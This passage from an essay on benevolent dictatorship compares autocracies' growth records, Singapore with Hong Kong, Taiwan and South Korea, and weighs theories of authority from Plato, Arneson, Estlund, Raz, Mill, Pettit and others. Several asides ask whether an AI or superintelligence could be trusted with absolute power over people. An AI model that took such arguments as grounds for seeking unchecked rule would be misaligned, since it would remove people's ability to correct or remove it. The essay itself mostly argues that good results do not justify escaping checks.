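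The kind of autocracy also matters. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) uses data on 179 countries between 1960 and 2010 to compare personalist regimes, where power belongs to one person or a narrow circle, with dictatorships that have working institutions. The Harris School of Public Policy's summary gives structured parties, legislatures and military constraints as examples of such institutions. Dictatorships that had them grew about as fast as democracies. Wherever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in personalist regimes, and Blattman and colleagues traced it to some combination of low private investment, poor public goods and conflict.

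This is awkward for the argument from benevolent dictatorship, because a ruler with absolute power has no party or parliament that can restrain him. Lee's Singapore, with its disciplined party, capable cabinet and reliable commercial courts, looks much more like the institutional kind. Rizio and Skali describe a theory by the economists Besley and Kudamatsu that explains why such regimes can do well. An autocrat has to deliver growth if the group that put him in power is secure enough to replace him when he fails. On that account, the good results come from a check on the ruler, so they don't support removing such checks.

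All these comparisons depend on official figures, which autocrats have the motive and means to inflate. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported growth with satellite measurements of night-time light, which tracks economic activity and is hard to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. He told the Harris School of Public Policy that governments inflate figures for public investment and government spending, but not for trade, because other countries can check those.

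If autocracies exaggerated as much in earlier decades, their real record is worse than the studies above suggest. But the satellite data cover 1992 to 2013, after all three leaders had left office, and give no reason to think that Singapore invented its boom. Outsiders could check some of that growth, since much of the economy was foreign trade and visitors could see the new flats.

### Singapore beside Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea

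We can't tell from averages whether Lee was an exception. It is better to compare Singapore with similar places under other rulers, as Spruk and colleagues tried to do for Slovenia. The usual comparison is with Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, whose economies also began to grow quickly in those decades. The incomes below come from the historical series begun by the economist Angus Maddison and are in 1990 dollars, like the earlier figures for Turkey and Singapore.

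| | Income per head, 1960 | Income per head, 1990 | Increase | Who governed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $2,300 | $14,000 | about 6 times | Lee and the PAP |
| Hong Kong | $3,100 | $17,500 | nearly 6 times | Governors sent from London |
| Taiwan | $1,400 | $9,900 | about 7 times | One party, under martial law until 1987 |
| South Korea | $1,200 | $8,700 | about 7 times | Mostly military-backed rulers until 1987 |

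Singapore grew far faster than most of the world, but about as fast as the others in this group. Hong Kong had five governors in those thirty years. Taiwan kept growing after its ruler Chiang Kai-shek died in 1975 and after his son and successor, Chiang Ching-kuo, died in 1988. South Korea's economy shrank in 1980, after President Park Chung-hee was assassinated, but it soon recovered and continued to grow quickly after the country began to elect its presidents freely in 1987. All four places grew six- or sevenfold under very different leaders, so the explanation probably lies mainly in what they had in common. They all expanded schooling, invested heavily and sold manufactured goods to rich countries that were willing to buy them. They could also copy technology developed elsewhere.

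The comparison doesn't show that democracy would have done as well. For most of the period, voters in all four places had no realistic chance of replacing their government. An admirer of strong rule could argue that all four needed such a government to hold down wages or, in Taiwan and South Korea, to take land from landlords. The best reply is Japan. Easterly notes that a World Bank-sponsored commission studied thirteen long booms, and only Japan's happened in a democracy. So a democracy can grow that fast, but one case doesn't show what Singapore's voters would have chosen.

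People group the four together only because they succeeded, so they are also not a fair sample of Asian strongmen. Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Ne Win in Burma held unaccountable power in the same region and decades, and their countries ended up far poorer than those the four ruled.

Lee's defenders have a stronger case when they compare him with the people who might have governed instead. If the Barisan Sosialis had won in 1963, it might have scared off foreign investors, as socialist governments in many new states did. Singapore also had to build its own army, which Hong Kong never did. They can then credit Lee with avoiding a likely failure, even if Singapore's growth was ordinary for the group. That is plausible, but we can't know what the Barisan would have done in office, and Lee's own party called itself socialist too. Some of the credit for the economy also belongs to Goh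 Keng Swee.

Lee's personal influence may have been greater on corruption and housing than on growth. But Hong Kong's governors, whom hardly anyone has called benevolent dictators, also set up a powerful anti-corruption commission in 1974 and housed close to half the population in public flats.

### Praising a ruler afterwards and choosing one beforehand

Suppose one autocrat in ten is good, meaning that his rule makes the country better off. Suppose also that good autocrats have strong records 60% of the time, while the others have them only 10% of the time, when they are lucky or inherit a boom. Out of 1,000 autocrats, 100 are good, and 60 of those have strong records. Of the other 900, 90 have strong records. So only 60 of the 150 autocrats with strong records are good, which means that an autocrat with a strong record has only a 40% chance of being good.

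A strong record still raises the chance that the ruler is good from 10% to 40%. That chance also depends heavily on how common good autocrats are. If one in four were good, the same record would raise the chance to 67%. The true share is unknown, but Rizio and Skali's count gives little reason to think it is high.

A historian studying Lee's career has much more evidence than growth figures. The historian can read what Lee's colleagues proposed, see which decisions he made against advice, and compare Singapore with Hong Kong. This evidence might justify much more confidence than 40%, and a historian could reasonably conclude from it that Lee governed well.

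People deciding whether to give someone absolute power are in a much worse position, because there is no record of that rule yet. In the illustration, they face the original odds of one in ten. A candidate's earlier career or tests of an AI before it rules might improve those odds, but the people choosing would still have to consider every ruler they might get, including one like Bokassa, and not just the one who turned out well, as admirers do when they point to Lee.

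They also lose the main benefit of finding out. A bad first term is useful information when people can remove the leader. Under absolute power, they may learn just as much about the ruler but be unable to act on it.

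## Whether good results can give a right to rule

Suppose people could resolve this uncertainty and know in advance that one ruler would govern better than any alternative, including elections. Simmons would say that this still gives the ruler no right to their obedience, just as a firm that clears someone's snow without being asked has no right to charge for it. But bad government kills people, and several philosophers have argued that when so much is at stake, good results give a ruler authority, or at least give everyone else a duty to cooperate.

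### Plato's navigator

The oldest of these arguments is that those who know most should rule, a view called epistocracy. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, names Plato as perhaps its most influential source. In the *Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship whose owner is strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, insist that nobody can teach navigation, and admire whoever can talk or bully the owner into handing over the helm. They dismiss the one real navigator as a stargazer. Plato thought cities' troubles would not end until philosophers ruled. To keep these rulers honest he denied them private property and families, and he made them train until they were fifty.

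In the *Statesman*, another of his dialogues, the main speaker argues that a doctor who cures people by skill is still a doctor whether or not the patients are willing, and that a true ruler is likewise still a ruler whether or not the subjects are willing. On this view, consent plays no part in making rule rightful.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl called Plato's proposal guardianship and took it seriously as democracy's oldest rival. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises his reply, which is that guardianship demands more knowledge and virtue than anyone could realistically have, and that no identifiable group has ever shown that it has them. Dahl thought guardians would need to know which ends are worth pursuing as well as how to reach them. Plato's navigator only needs to know how to reach the port, because the passengers have already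 chosen it. Suppose a dam would bring cheap power to a million people and flood the homes of ten thousand. An engineer can estimate both numbers, but deciding whether to build the dam also requires a judgment about whether the benefit justifies the harm.

Dahl also thought the comparison with doctors overlooked a patient's ability to change doctors. She can delegate a decision to her doctor without giving up final control over it, but guardianship takes that control away. This objection would apply even if someone met Plato's demands, which Rost thinks a superintelligence might appear to do.

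Plato later became less confident. In the *Laws*, he wrote that no human being could hold absolute power without becoming arrogant and unjust, and he recommended the rule of law as second best.

### Power as a tool

The American philosophers Richard Arneson and Steven Wall hold that good results are what justify giving anyone power over others. Arneson (2009) opens *Democracy is not intrinsically just* with a line from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, "things belong to people who are good for them". In the play, a judge gives a child to the servant who raised him instead of the mother who abandoned him. Arneson makes a similar claim about political power. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), he describes a political system as a tool to be judged entirely by its consequences for everyone, compared with those of the available alternatives.

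Arneson illustrates this with five strangers stranded on a steep mountain, who must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers and two have never climbed. The beginners ask for an equal vote on the route, since the decision affects everyone equally. The climbers refuse and, being stronger, impose their own decisions. Arneson sides with the climbers because he thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if doing so makes it worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm.

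To answer the objection that people put up with things in an emergency that they would not accept for life, Arneson makes the mountain so tall that the five spend the rest of their lives descending it. He still sees no right to a vote. The example is persuasive, but mostly because it leaves out what makes politics difficult. All five agree that the aim is to get down alive, and the three have already guided people to safety. Citizens disagree about aims as well as how to achieve them. The story also gives us no reason to suspect that the three will keep the best food for themselves, whereas rulers whom nobody can check often put their own interests first.

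Arneson's second example better explains why anyone should obey. A boat full of refugees sinks off a beach. The sunbathers have a duty to help, at least when helping doesn't demand too much of them, and only the few with lifeguard training can organise a rescue that will save everyone. Each sunbather must therefore follow the lifeguards' orders, although she never agreed to be under their command. Swimming out alone or praying to the ocean gods wouldn't fulfil her duty. Arneson applies this to government, arguing that life without one is so dangerous, especially for vulnerable people, that everyone has a duty to support one that works. If only an undemocratic government could work (he calls this a "big if"), people would have a duty to cooperate with it.

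This is probably the best reply to Simmons, because the duty doesn't depend on the sunbathers having received a benefit. But they owe it to the people in the water, so if someone else on the beach could run the rescue better, the sunbathers should follow her instead, and the lifeguards would have no right to complain. Arneson accepts this, and says his view isn't that competent people have a right to rule, because competence matters only so far as giving them power produces better outcomes. Experts might make better laws and still leave people worse off, for instance if voting encourages public spirit and a willingness to cooperate. He supports democracy because he thinks it usually has the best results.

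Even if we judge rulers only by results, no ruler has a lasting claim to power. His claim ends when an alternative becomes available that would be better even after accounting for the drawbacks of switching. A ruler with absolute power can refuse to leave, and he can also prevent the alternative from developing. Arneson also limits the methods such a ruler may use. He imagines a single party that holds all political power but protects free speech, fair trials and equal opportunity, and he admits that it might turn to repression if its hold on power were insecure. In that case it should give way to another government, because "'Justice' delivered by gulags is not justice." The same objection largely applies to Goli Otok, the prison camp in Tito's Yugoslavia.

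### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund divides the argument that knowledge gives a right to rule into three steps: there are truths about what governments should do, some people know these truths better than others, and those people should therefore have authority over the rest. He accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he replied to the economist Bryan Caplan in an exchange about giving economists more votes: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Someone who knows what the law should be still has to show that she may impose it.

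Estlund thinks this further argument must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. A view qualifies if it is reasonable enough to deserve an answer, even if mistaken, so a violent racist's refusal doesn't count. Estlund compares expertise to religion in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. One religion may be true and have implications for politics, but its followers can't use it to justify coercing people who reasonably doubt it.

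Suppose a country gives university graduates two votes each on the grounds that they know more economics. Even if they do, they may come mostly from richer families and share blind spots that no examination detects. A reasonable person could suspect that these blind spots outweigh the extra knowledge, and Estlund thinks that suspicion is enough to defeat the proposal. The suspicion is stronger when the expert is one person, with a single family background, ethnic group and set of friends.

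He also objects that under such a system some people are "formally and permanently subjected to the rule of certain others" (quoted in Landa and Pevnick 2019). Under majority rule, people who lose one vote can win the next. Landa and Pevnick reply that this defends direct democracy better than representative democracy, in which members of parliament hold power that ordinary citizens lack. That is a fair point, though voters can remove members of parliament from office.

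Mulligan objects more generally that the acceptability requirement would rule out democracy too, since a reasonable person could refuse to be governed by a majority that knows very little. Estlund answers that equal votes don't rank anyone above anyone else, so there is no claim of superiority to reject. This helps, but it seems to make the test easier for democracy to pass than for its rivals.

In 2011, the philosopher Jason Brennan published a reply that tried to avoid Estlund's question. He agreed that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to be boss, but argued that incompetence can disqualify people from having power over others. If a jury convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence, it wrongs him, and he has a right not to be punished on its verdict. Brennan thinks an ignorant electorate wrongs the people it governs in the same way. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argued that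 we ought to adopt some form of epistocracy if it would work better than democracy, even after accounting for the abuses we could realistically expect.

Brennan's argument is hard to use in defence of a dictator. If people have a right to competent decisions, they have it against every ruler, and they need some way to enforce it when a ruler stops listening to evidence. The systems Brennan considers, such as extra votes for people who pass a test, keep elections and share power among many people, so they are much closer to an ordinary democracy than to Tito's Yugoslavia.

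Political meritocracy, which the Canadian theorist Daniel A. Bell defended in *The China Model* (2015), comes closer to rule by a leader. In the system Bell describes, villages hold elections, while top leaders rise through decades of examinations and promotions. These leaders would have proved themselves in smaller jobs, which a newly elected president may not have done. As Arneson notes, Bell doesn't claim that China's government is legitimate on these grounds, and suggests only tentatively that a genuine meritocracy might be. Bell also proposed that a referendum could help to legitimate a meritocracy, which would make its legitimacy depend partly on consent.

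Arneson points out that even a perfect meritocracy would be unacceptable if it produced worse results than a system that promoted less able people. In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Bagg gives a reason why it might produce worse results. He thinks democracy's real advantage is that it spreads power, and he doubts that a more centralised system could be as safe, however carefully it chose its leaders. A promotion system selects people for how they behave while someone above them can still stop their careers, so it can't test how they'll behave once nobody is above them.

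Estlund doesn't think he has settled the question. In *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019) he discusses a possible right not to be subject to the legal power of people who are not equally subject to yours. Almost everyone accepts an exception for children, who can't vote, usually because they are considered not competent enough. If a large enough gap in competence justifies that exception, a large enough gap between adults might justify another. Estlund also allows that an undemocratic system could in principle be so much better, and even so much more just, that a requirement of equal power would be hard to defend. He thinks democrats can answer this challenge but insists that they must. His argument therefore shows that being right isn't enough to give someone a right to rule, but it leaves open whether an enormous difference in results would be.

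### Raz and the order to boil water

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked how anyone can be justified in subjecting her will to another's. His answer, called the service conception, is that an authority's role is to help people do what they already have reason to do.

Its central claim is the normal justification thesis. The normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

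Suppose a flood has contaminated the water in some streets of a town. Every household already has a reason to boil unsafe water and a reason not to waste fuel boiling safe water. Households that judge by look and smell make the right choice six times out of ten. The health department tests the pipes and issues an order for each street, and its orders are right nine times out of ten. A household that follows the orders will more often do what it has reason to do, so the department passes Raz's test.

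The example also shows why Raz thinks an order should replace a person's own judgement instead of being one more consideration to weigh. If a resident obeys only when the order matches what she already thinks, she does what she would have done without it and is still right only six times out of ten. She benefits from the order only if she also obeys when she disagrees.

Authority of this kind varies from person to person and from subject to subject. A microbiologist who can test her own tap more accurately than the department may have no duty to follow its order, unless her neighbours need everyone to act together. The department's expertise on water gives it no authority over bedtimes. Governments usually claim far more authority than they have, and *Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority* explains that Raz concludes there is no general obligation to obey the law.

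*The Service Conception* also makes the normal justification thesis only one of several conditions. Another, the independence condition, requires that acting correctly on the matter be more important than deciding for oneself. A government matchmaker might arrange happier marriages than people manage on their own, but most of us need to choose a partner ourselves, even if we choose badly. When the question is whether to boil water, acting correctly is more important. Pandemic rules were sometimes harder to classify. An order that kept a woman from her dying father might have prevented infections, but it also decided something that was at least partly hers to decide.

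Raz's theory is the most useful for a defender of benevolent rule because it explains how a ruler could have real authority over people who never consented. It would support much of what Lee's government did about housing and disease. But the theory requires authority to be justified one policy at a time, so success with housing wouldn't give Lee authority to decide who could criticise him. The independence condition also counts against Atatürk's hat law and Singapore's penalties for having a third child, even if Singapore's government was right about the population.

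People also need a way to tell whether a ruler passes the test. They needn't understand his reasoning, but Rost notes that on Raz's view they must be able to assess his record independently. All three leaders restricted the newspapers that would have helped people do this. If a ruler hides his failures, his orders may still be good, but his subjects no longer have grounds for trusting them.

The American moral philosopher Stephen Darwall objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that doing better by following someone's orders is the wrong kind of reason for that person to have authority. A saver might be richer at sixty if she obeyed a financial adviser in everything. That makes it sensible to obey, but the adviser can't demand obedience or hold her to account for spending the money on a holiday.

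Other critics focus on how a political authority makes its decisions. Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's thesis is the wrong test for whether a democratic government is legitimate. Marmor argues in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that legitimacy depends partly on fairness, which in politics requires an equal distribution of power. Raz took up a milder version of this criticism, that political authority needs some special bond between rulers and ruled, and considered whether consent or identification with a community could create that bond. He modified parts of his account but kept defending it.

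Darwall's objection seems strong against a ruler who claims obedience only because people would be better off obeying. It is weaker when disobedience harms others. If the resident who ignores the order infects her neighbours, they have standing to complain. But the complaint is theirs, and more argument is needed to show that a particular ruler may enforce it on their behalf.

### Equality that people can see

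The philosopher Thomas Christiano grounds democracy in what he calls public equality, the principle that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. People's views of what makes a policy fair lean towards their own interests and experience, usually without their noticing. If one person decides for everyone, the others must live in a world shaped by his judgement and cannot check that he gave their interests equal weight. An equal vote lets even the losing side see that they were treated as equals.

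Singapore set ethnic limits in public housing blocks to mix neighbours. Where a block had reached its limit for Chinese residents, a Malay or Indian owner could not sell to a Chinese buyer, and so had fewer possible buyers. The policy may still have been fair on balance, but Christiano would argue that the owners it disadvantaged needed an equal say in deciding whether it was fair.

But equal votes don't guarantee equal treatment. Arneson describes Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, where a stable Protestant majority could use democratic procedures to keep Catholics subordinate. A ruler who protected the minority might have treated people more equally in most parts of life, though not in politics. Christiano can reply that a majority loses its authority when it denies some citizens their basic rights, but that doesn't give authority to the ruler who replaces it.

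### Rawls on benevolent absolutism

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), a book about how liberal countries should treat others, the American political philosopher John Rawls called a society under such a ruler a "benevolent absolutism". Such a society respects human rights, by which Rawls meant a short list that includes security and subsistence, freedom from slavery, some freedom of conscience, personal property and treating similar cases alike. Rawls did not count it as well ordered, because it gives its members no meaningful role in making political decisions.

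Rawls thought a society could be well ordered without being democratic. It could instead have a "decent consultation hierarchy", in which the government must consult the groups that make up society, let them dissent and answer them seriously. A benevolent absolutism doesn't meet even this standard, which is much less demanding than democracy.

Rawls thought outsiders may not attack a benevolent absolutism, which has a right to defend itself as long as it respects human rights and isn't aggressive. But he did not include it among the peoples who deal with one another as equals in good standing. Adult children don't have to obey a domineering father just because strangers may have no right to break into his house and stop him. Similarly, a country's right not to be invaded doesn't give its ruler a right to be obeyed.

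### Safety first, and for how long

Results seem to matter most when people may die without quick action. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, the political theorist Mittiga (2021) argues for emergency power on this basis. A government has what he calls foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe now and in future, and contingent legitimacy if it uses power in ways they find acceptable. Those ways vary with time and place, and today they usually include elections and individual rights. Normally a government can have both kinds of legitimacy. When it can't, Mittiga thinks safety comes first, because nobody can enjoy rights or hold elections for long in a society that has collapsed.

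Democracies already act as if emergencies can justify restricting rights. Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court during the American Civil War, and many governments banned gatherings and postponed elections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mittiga thinks climate change could justify comparable measures, such as limits on meat or on who can stand for office, if nothing milder would work. He intends this as a warning that delaying climate action may make such measures necessary.

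Mittiga accepts emergency powers only if they are necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the danger requires, and only if the government isn't the source of the danger. He argues that Chile's government did not meet these conditions in 2019, when it answered protests over a rise in metro fares with soldiers and curfews, because it could have calmed the protests by talking and the threat was mainly to the government itself. He also holds that good climate policy alone would not make a fully authoritarian government legitimate. He leaves open whether people have a duty to obey a legitimate government, so he defends something weaker than a right to rule in Simmons's sense.

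Critics deny that climate change is this kind of emergency. Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, argue that democracies handle climate change better than authoritarian governments do, and that emergency powers should be reserved for sudden, temporary dangers. Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, replies that the evidence shows no clear advantage for either kind of government. He then imagines that scientists find an asteroid likely to hit the Earth by the end of the century, and that only decades of work starting now could prevent a catastrophe. Most people would call this an emergency, even though the danger is neither sudden nor brief.

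The asteroid example is convincing, but it makes the argument more dangerous, because if emergencies can last for decades, so can the powers they justify. Brinkmann (2025), in *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, a review of Mittiga's later book, adds that safety is a matter of degree. Every society lives with some crime and risk, and citizens have to decide how much to accept. A patient who will otherwise die should obviously change how she lives, but one who faces only a somewhat worse life may reasonably keep some of her habits. So a ruler who puts safety first is often making a choice that belongs to the public.

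The Roman Republic limited a dictator's term to six months. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* uses Rome to show how a democracy can act quickly, and warns that a holder of emergency powers may abuse them and make them permanent. If a danger lasts longer, a law could state in advance what would end the emergency and let someone other than the ruler decide when that has happened. For instance, the order to boil water might end after ten days of clean tests, and a court could lift it if the department refused to.

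Such a rule limits the emergency power, and without one nobody can make the ruler respect Mittiga's conditions. The Sheikh Said revolt in Turkey was a real emergency, but the law passed to deal with it long outlasted the fighting, so the revolt can't justify most of what the government did under that law.

### The theories applied to Atatürk, Tito and Lee

Each row of the table contains a question about a ruler, drawn from one of these theories. The answers are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections, and a defender of any of the three theories could dispute some of them.

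| | Atatürk | Tito | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do better than any available alternative? | Unclear: the party he closed in 1925 also wanted a secular republic | Doubtful after he purged the reformers in 1971–72 | Plausible but unproven |
| Did people act better on their own reasons by obeying him? | Often on schooling, not on hats or shrines | Perhaps on peace between the republics, not on denouncing friends | Often on housing and health, not on family size or criticism |
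| Could every reasonable point of view accept his power? | No | No | Not his power to detain; his other powers come closer |
| Could people see that he treated them as equals? | No, least of all in Dersim | Republics had equal standing, but citizens had no free vote | Partly: votes were equal, but chances to compete were not |
| Was his country a benevolent absolutism in Rawls's sense? | No, because of the killing in Dersim | Not while Goli Otok was open | Nearly, though it detained people without trial and gave voters more say than the term implies |
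| Did an emergency justify his powers? | Some of them, for a few months in 1925 | Some of them, while a Soviet invasion was possible | Perhaps some arrests in 1963, but not those of 1987 |

The first row is the hardest to answer, partly because each leader shut out or imprisoned the people who might have shown what another government could do.

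## Whether a benevolent ruler still wrongs the people ruled

A benevolent ruler could in principle govern well enough to pass any test of results. Several philosophers have argued that he would still wrong the people he ruled. They disagree about what those people would lose: security, equality with the ruler, the chance to develop their own abilities, or their standing as adults with rights.

Arguments that a benevolent ruler still wrongs the people ruled can be objections from risk or from status. An objection from risk is that the ruler might turn cruel or make a serious mistake, so a safer ruler weakens it. An objection from status is about the position people are in when someone else holds all the power over them. It would still apply if everyone knew that the ruler would never turn cruel or make a serious mistake, so only objections of this kind could apply to a flawless AI.

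### Diderot on the just and enlightened despot

Denis Diderot, the French philosopher who edited the *Encyclopédie*, was once comfortable with absolute monarchy. Adamovsky (2001) notes in *Formas de gobierno y despotismo en el último Diderot* that Diderot advised people in an early article to obey even an unjust king. He changed his mind after 1771, when Louis XV's chancellor, Maupeou, broke up the parlements, the high courts that could delay royal edicts. The French monarchy had seemed limited until this ambitious minister removed the limits.

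The next year Diderot attacked the saying that the happiest government would be a just and enlightened despot's. In the fragment, quoted by Malbranque in *Dictionnaire de la tradition libérale française*, he points out that the despot may want something his subjects do not. It would then be wrong to strip them of their rights, even for their own benefit, because a ruler can abuse his power by doing good as well as by doing harm. Diderot thought a good king was society's steward rather than its father. A steward who drains a marsh that the owner told him to leave alone oversteps his authority, even if the land becomes more valuable. This is an objection from status, because the despot does wrong despite being just and wise.

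Diderot's more famous objection is about risk. In an English version on Quotewise, a collection of quotations, he calls such a ruler's virtues "the most dangerous and the surest form of seduction" because they get people used to loving and serving whoever comes next, however wicked or stupid. He thought three rulers in a row like Elizabeth I would have enslaved the English. Turkey's history partly supports him. Atatürk's successor, İnönü, imposed the wartime wealth tax, though he also let an opposition compete. The objection would not apply to a ruler who never died and never changed.

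Diderot wanted subjects to have a right of opposition, which he called natural, inalienable and sacred. Catherine II of Russia had called an elected commission to draft a legal code, but she suspended it in 1768 and never recalled it in full. Diderot hoped she would make it permanent. On his way home from Russia in 1774, he began his *Observations sur le Nakaz*, a commentary on her instructions to the commission. Catherine read it after his death and dismissed it as babble, and nobody in Russia could make her answer it.

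### Kant on paternal government

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant argued that the purpose of law is to let each person's freedom coexist with everyone else's. Law can't aim at happiness, because people disagree about what happiness is, and nobody may force his own idea of it on others. Under what Kant called a paternal government, the ruler treats his subjects like children who can't tell what is good for them. They have to wait for him to decide how they ought to be happy, and he wants them to be happy only if he is kind. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism" because the subjects have no rights left.

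Suppose the law requires landlords to repair leaking roofs, so a tenant can demand a repair. If a kindly king pays for every repair instead, the tenant stays just as dry, but the repair is a gift he has no right to demand. On Kant's view, he has lost his standing as someone with rights, even if the king never stops paying.

Kant's objection to paternal government is narrower than it looks, because it concerns the purpose of laws. It would apply to Singapore's compulsory treatment of drug users, so far as the aim was to protect them from themselves, but not to its laws against bribery. Kant didn't think subjects could resist or remove a ruler, and he limited the vote to adult men who supported themselves. Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* explains that he also used "despotism" in a separate sense, for a state in which the same person makes and carries out the laws.

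Kant went further and argued that one person can't decide for another without injustice, because the only people we can be sure of not wronging are ourselves. Laws therefore have to come from the united will of the people. This seems to rule out any single lawgiver, however wise, but Kant softened the requirement by counting a law as just if the whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would probably refuse at present. A war tax that falls on everyone in proportion passes this test, while one that exempts some landowners and burdens others of the same class fails. A perfect ruler could make only laws that pass and leave people to find happiness for themselves. Kant's objection therefore applies much less to such a ruler than to one who, like a perfect parent, decides what will make people happy.

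### Mill on people who never decide anything

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill first supposes that a good despot provides fair courts, light taxes and able officials. He points out that this assumes a lot, because the despot would have to know what was happening in every branch of government and every district, with only twenty-four hours a day. An AI could come much closer than any king to meeting that requirement. Mill then sets the difficulty aside and asks what would become of the people under "one man of superhuman mental activity".

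He thought they would become passive. Few people think hard about a question when their conclusions can't affect anything. They would still have to think at work and at home, and some would become scientists or officials, but most would understand public affairs only as well as someone who has never handled a tool understands a trade. Their sympathies would shrink too. People come to care about what they act for, so citizens with nothing to do for their country would stop caring about it and turn to money and amusement.

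Mill counted the improvement of the people themselves as the main part of good government, so he thought a despot who supplied everything else still governed badly. Suppose a town has to choose between repairing its old bridge and building a new one. If the residents decide, some of them will find out what bridges cost and listen to the people whose street would fill with traffic, and they will all have to live with the result if they choose badly. If a ruler always makes the better choice for them, nobody in the town learns how to make it.

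The evidence that good despots make people passive is mixed. In South Korea and Taiwan, decades of authoritarian rule left behind educated people who demanded democracy and got it. Mill partly foresaw this, writing that a despot who really educated his people would make them want to control their own affairs. So good despots don't reliably make people passive. Democracy also gives most people little practice in governing, because one vote among millions decides almost nothing. Mill knew this and hoped that juries and local office would provide much of that practice.

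Mill considered a despot who allowed a free press, local self-government and even elected councils. Sooner or later, he argued, a majority would oppose something the despot wanted. If the despot gave way, he would really be a constitutional king whom nobody could remove. If he refused, he would have to crush the opposition or eventually fall. Even while he held back, his subjects would know that he could take away their freedom at any moment, so they would be "legally slaves", though of an indulgent master. This last objection concerns the subjects' status, so it would apply even if the despot never used his power.

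Mill also shared Diderot's fear about successors. He thought Augustus's mild rule had prepared the Romans to put up with Tiberius, and he concluded that in a civilised country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one. This is hard to accept, because people who live through a mild reign can at least try to resist the next ruler, unlike those killed by a murderous one.

Mill's argument about passivity falls between objections about risk and objections about status. It can apply to a perfect ruler, because it doesn't require him to turn bad. But a perfect ruler who cared about his people's development would let them make real decisions, including some they would get wrong, and the objection would weaken as he let them decide more.

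### Lewis on being cured against one's will

In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis wrote that no tyranny may be worse to live under than one "sincerely exercised for the good of its victims". He was attacking the theory that the state should punish criminals only to cure them or to deter others, whether or not they deserve punishment. People often use the line more broadly, against benevolent dictators of every kind.

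Lewis objected that ordinary people can judge when a deserved sentence should end, while a cure lasts until the experts say it has worked. An offender who deserves two years in prison can complain in the third, but a patient can't, because his release depends only on whether the people holding him decide he is better. Lewis stressed that he was assuming good intentions. A robber baron may grow tired or have enough, but people who torment us for our own good do it with a clear conscience. Lewis added that curing us against our will of something we may not consider a disease treats us like infants or domestic animals.

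This describes parts of the three leaders' records well. Prisoners on Goli Otok had to keep proving that they had reformed, and Chia Thye Poh spent 23 years in detention without a sentence that could run out. The description has little to do with Singapore's flats or Turkey's schools. The comparison with robber barons is doubtful as a general rule, since most people would rather have lived under Lee Kuan Yew than under Bokassa. C. S. Lewis wrote only that the barons "may be" better.

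Lewis's claim that a well-meaning tyrant never stops is about risk, because it assumes that the tyrant is wrong about what people need. The insult of being cured against one's will is to one's status as a competent adult, and it remains even if the cure works. A man who is calmer and happier after compulsory treatment can still say that he was competent to refuse it and that nobody had the right to decide for him. Lewis discusses bad rulers only afterwards, when he imagines a government that classes religion as a neurosis and makes Christians disappear into institutions.

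### Pettit's kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave the objection from status its best-known modern form in *Republicanism* (1997). A slave whose kind master never interferes with him may do whatever he likes all his life, but he is still a slave. Pettit concludes that freedom is the absence of domination, and that someone dominates you if he can interfere in your choices as he pleases and you have no control over how he does it.

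Interference doesn't always involve domination. If you ask a friend to hide your cigarettes and she later refuses to hand them over, she is interfering with you on terms you set. Pettit thinks laws can also interfere without dominating when citizens share equal control over the government.

Pettit supports his definition of freedom with an argument about flattery. If freedom meant only that nobody was likely to stop you, a slave could become free by charming his master into leaving him alone. It seems wrong to call that freedom, because the slave still needs his master's goodwill for everything he does. Slaves in that position usually watch the master's moods and keep unwelcome opinions to themselves. They would have less reason to if they were certain of his kindness, but Pettit would say he still dominated them.

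The American political scientist Shadi Hamid applies this idea to politics in *The Problem of Democracy* (2022). He argues that if liberty requires the absence of domination, a benevolent dictator is a contradiction in terms. That goes a little too far, because a dictator can mean well while dominating people, though he can't stop dominating them without ceasing to be a dictator. Hamid also thinks domination prevents people from developing agency and moral responsibility, a claim that is close to Mill's and depends on the same mixed evidence.

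### The gentle giant

The philosophers Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter argue that a kindly power need not make anyone less free. They measure freedom by what other people prevent us from doing, or would prevent if we tried. Kramer imagines a giant who is far stronger, faster and cleverer than everyone else in his community and could easily become its tyrant. He hates the idea and lives quietly on his own. Kramer argues that the giant's existence does not make his neighbours less free if there is practically no chance that he will change his mind.

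Carter adds that we can explain what is wrong with ordinary masters without using the idea of domination. A slave whose master would whip him for speaking his mind may be able to speak today or avoid a whipping tomorrow, but he can't do both. He therefore lacks a combination of actions that a free person has.

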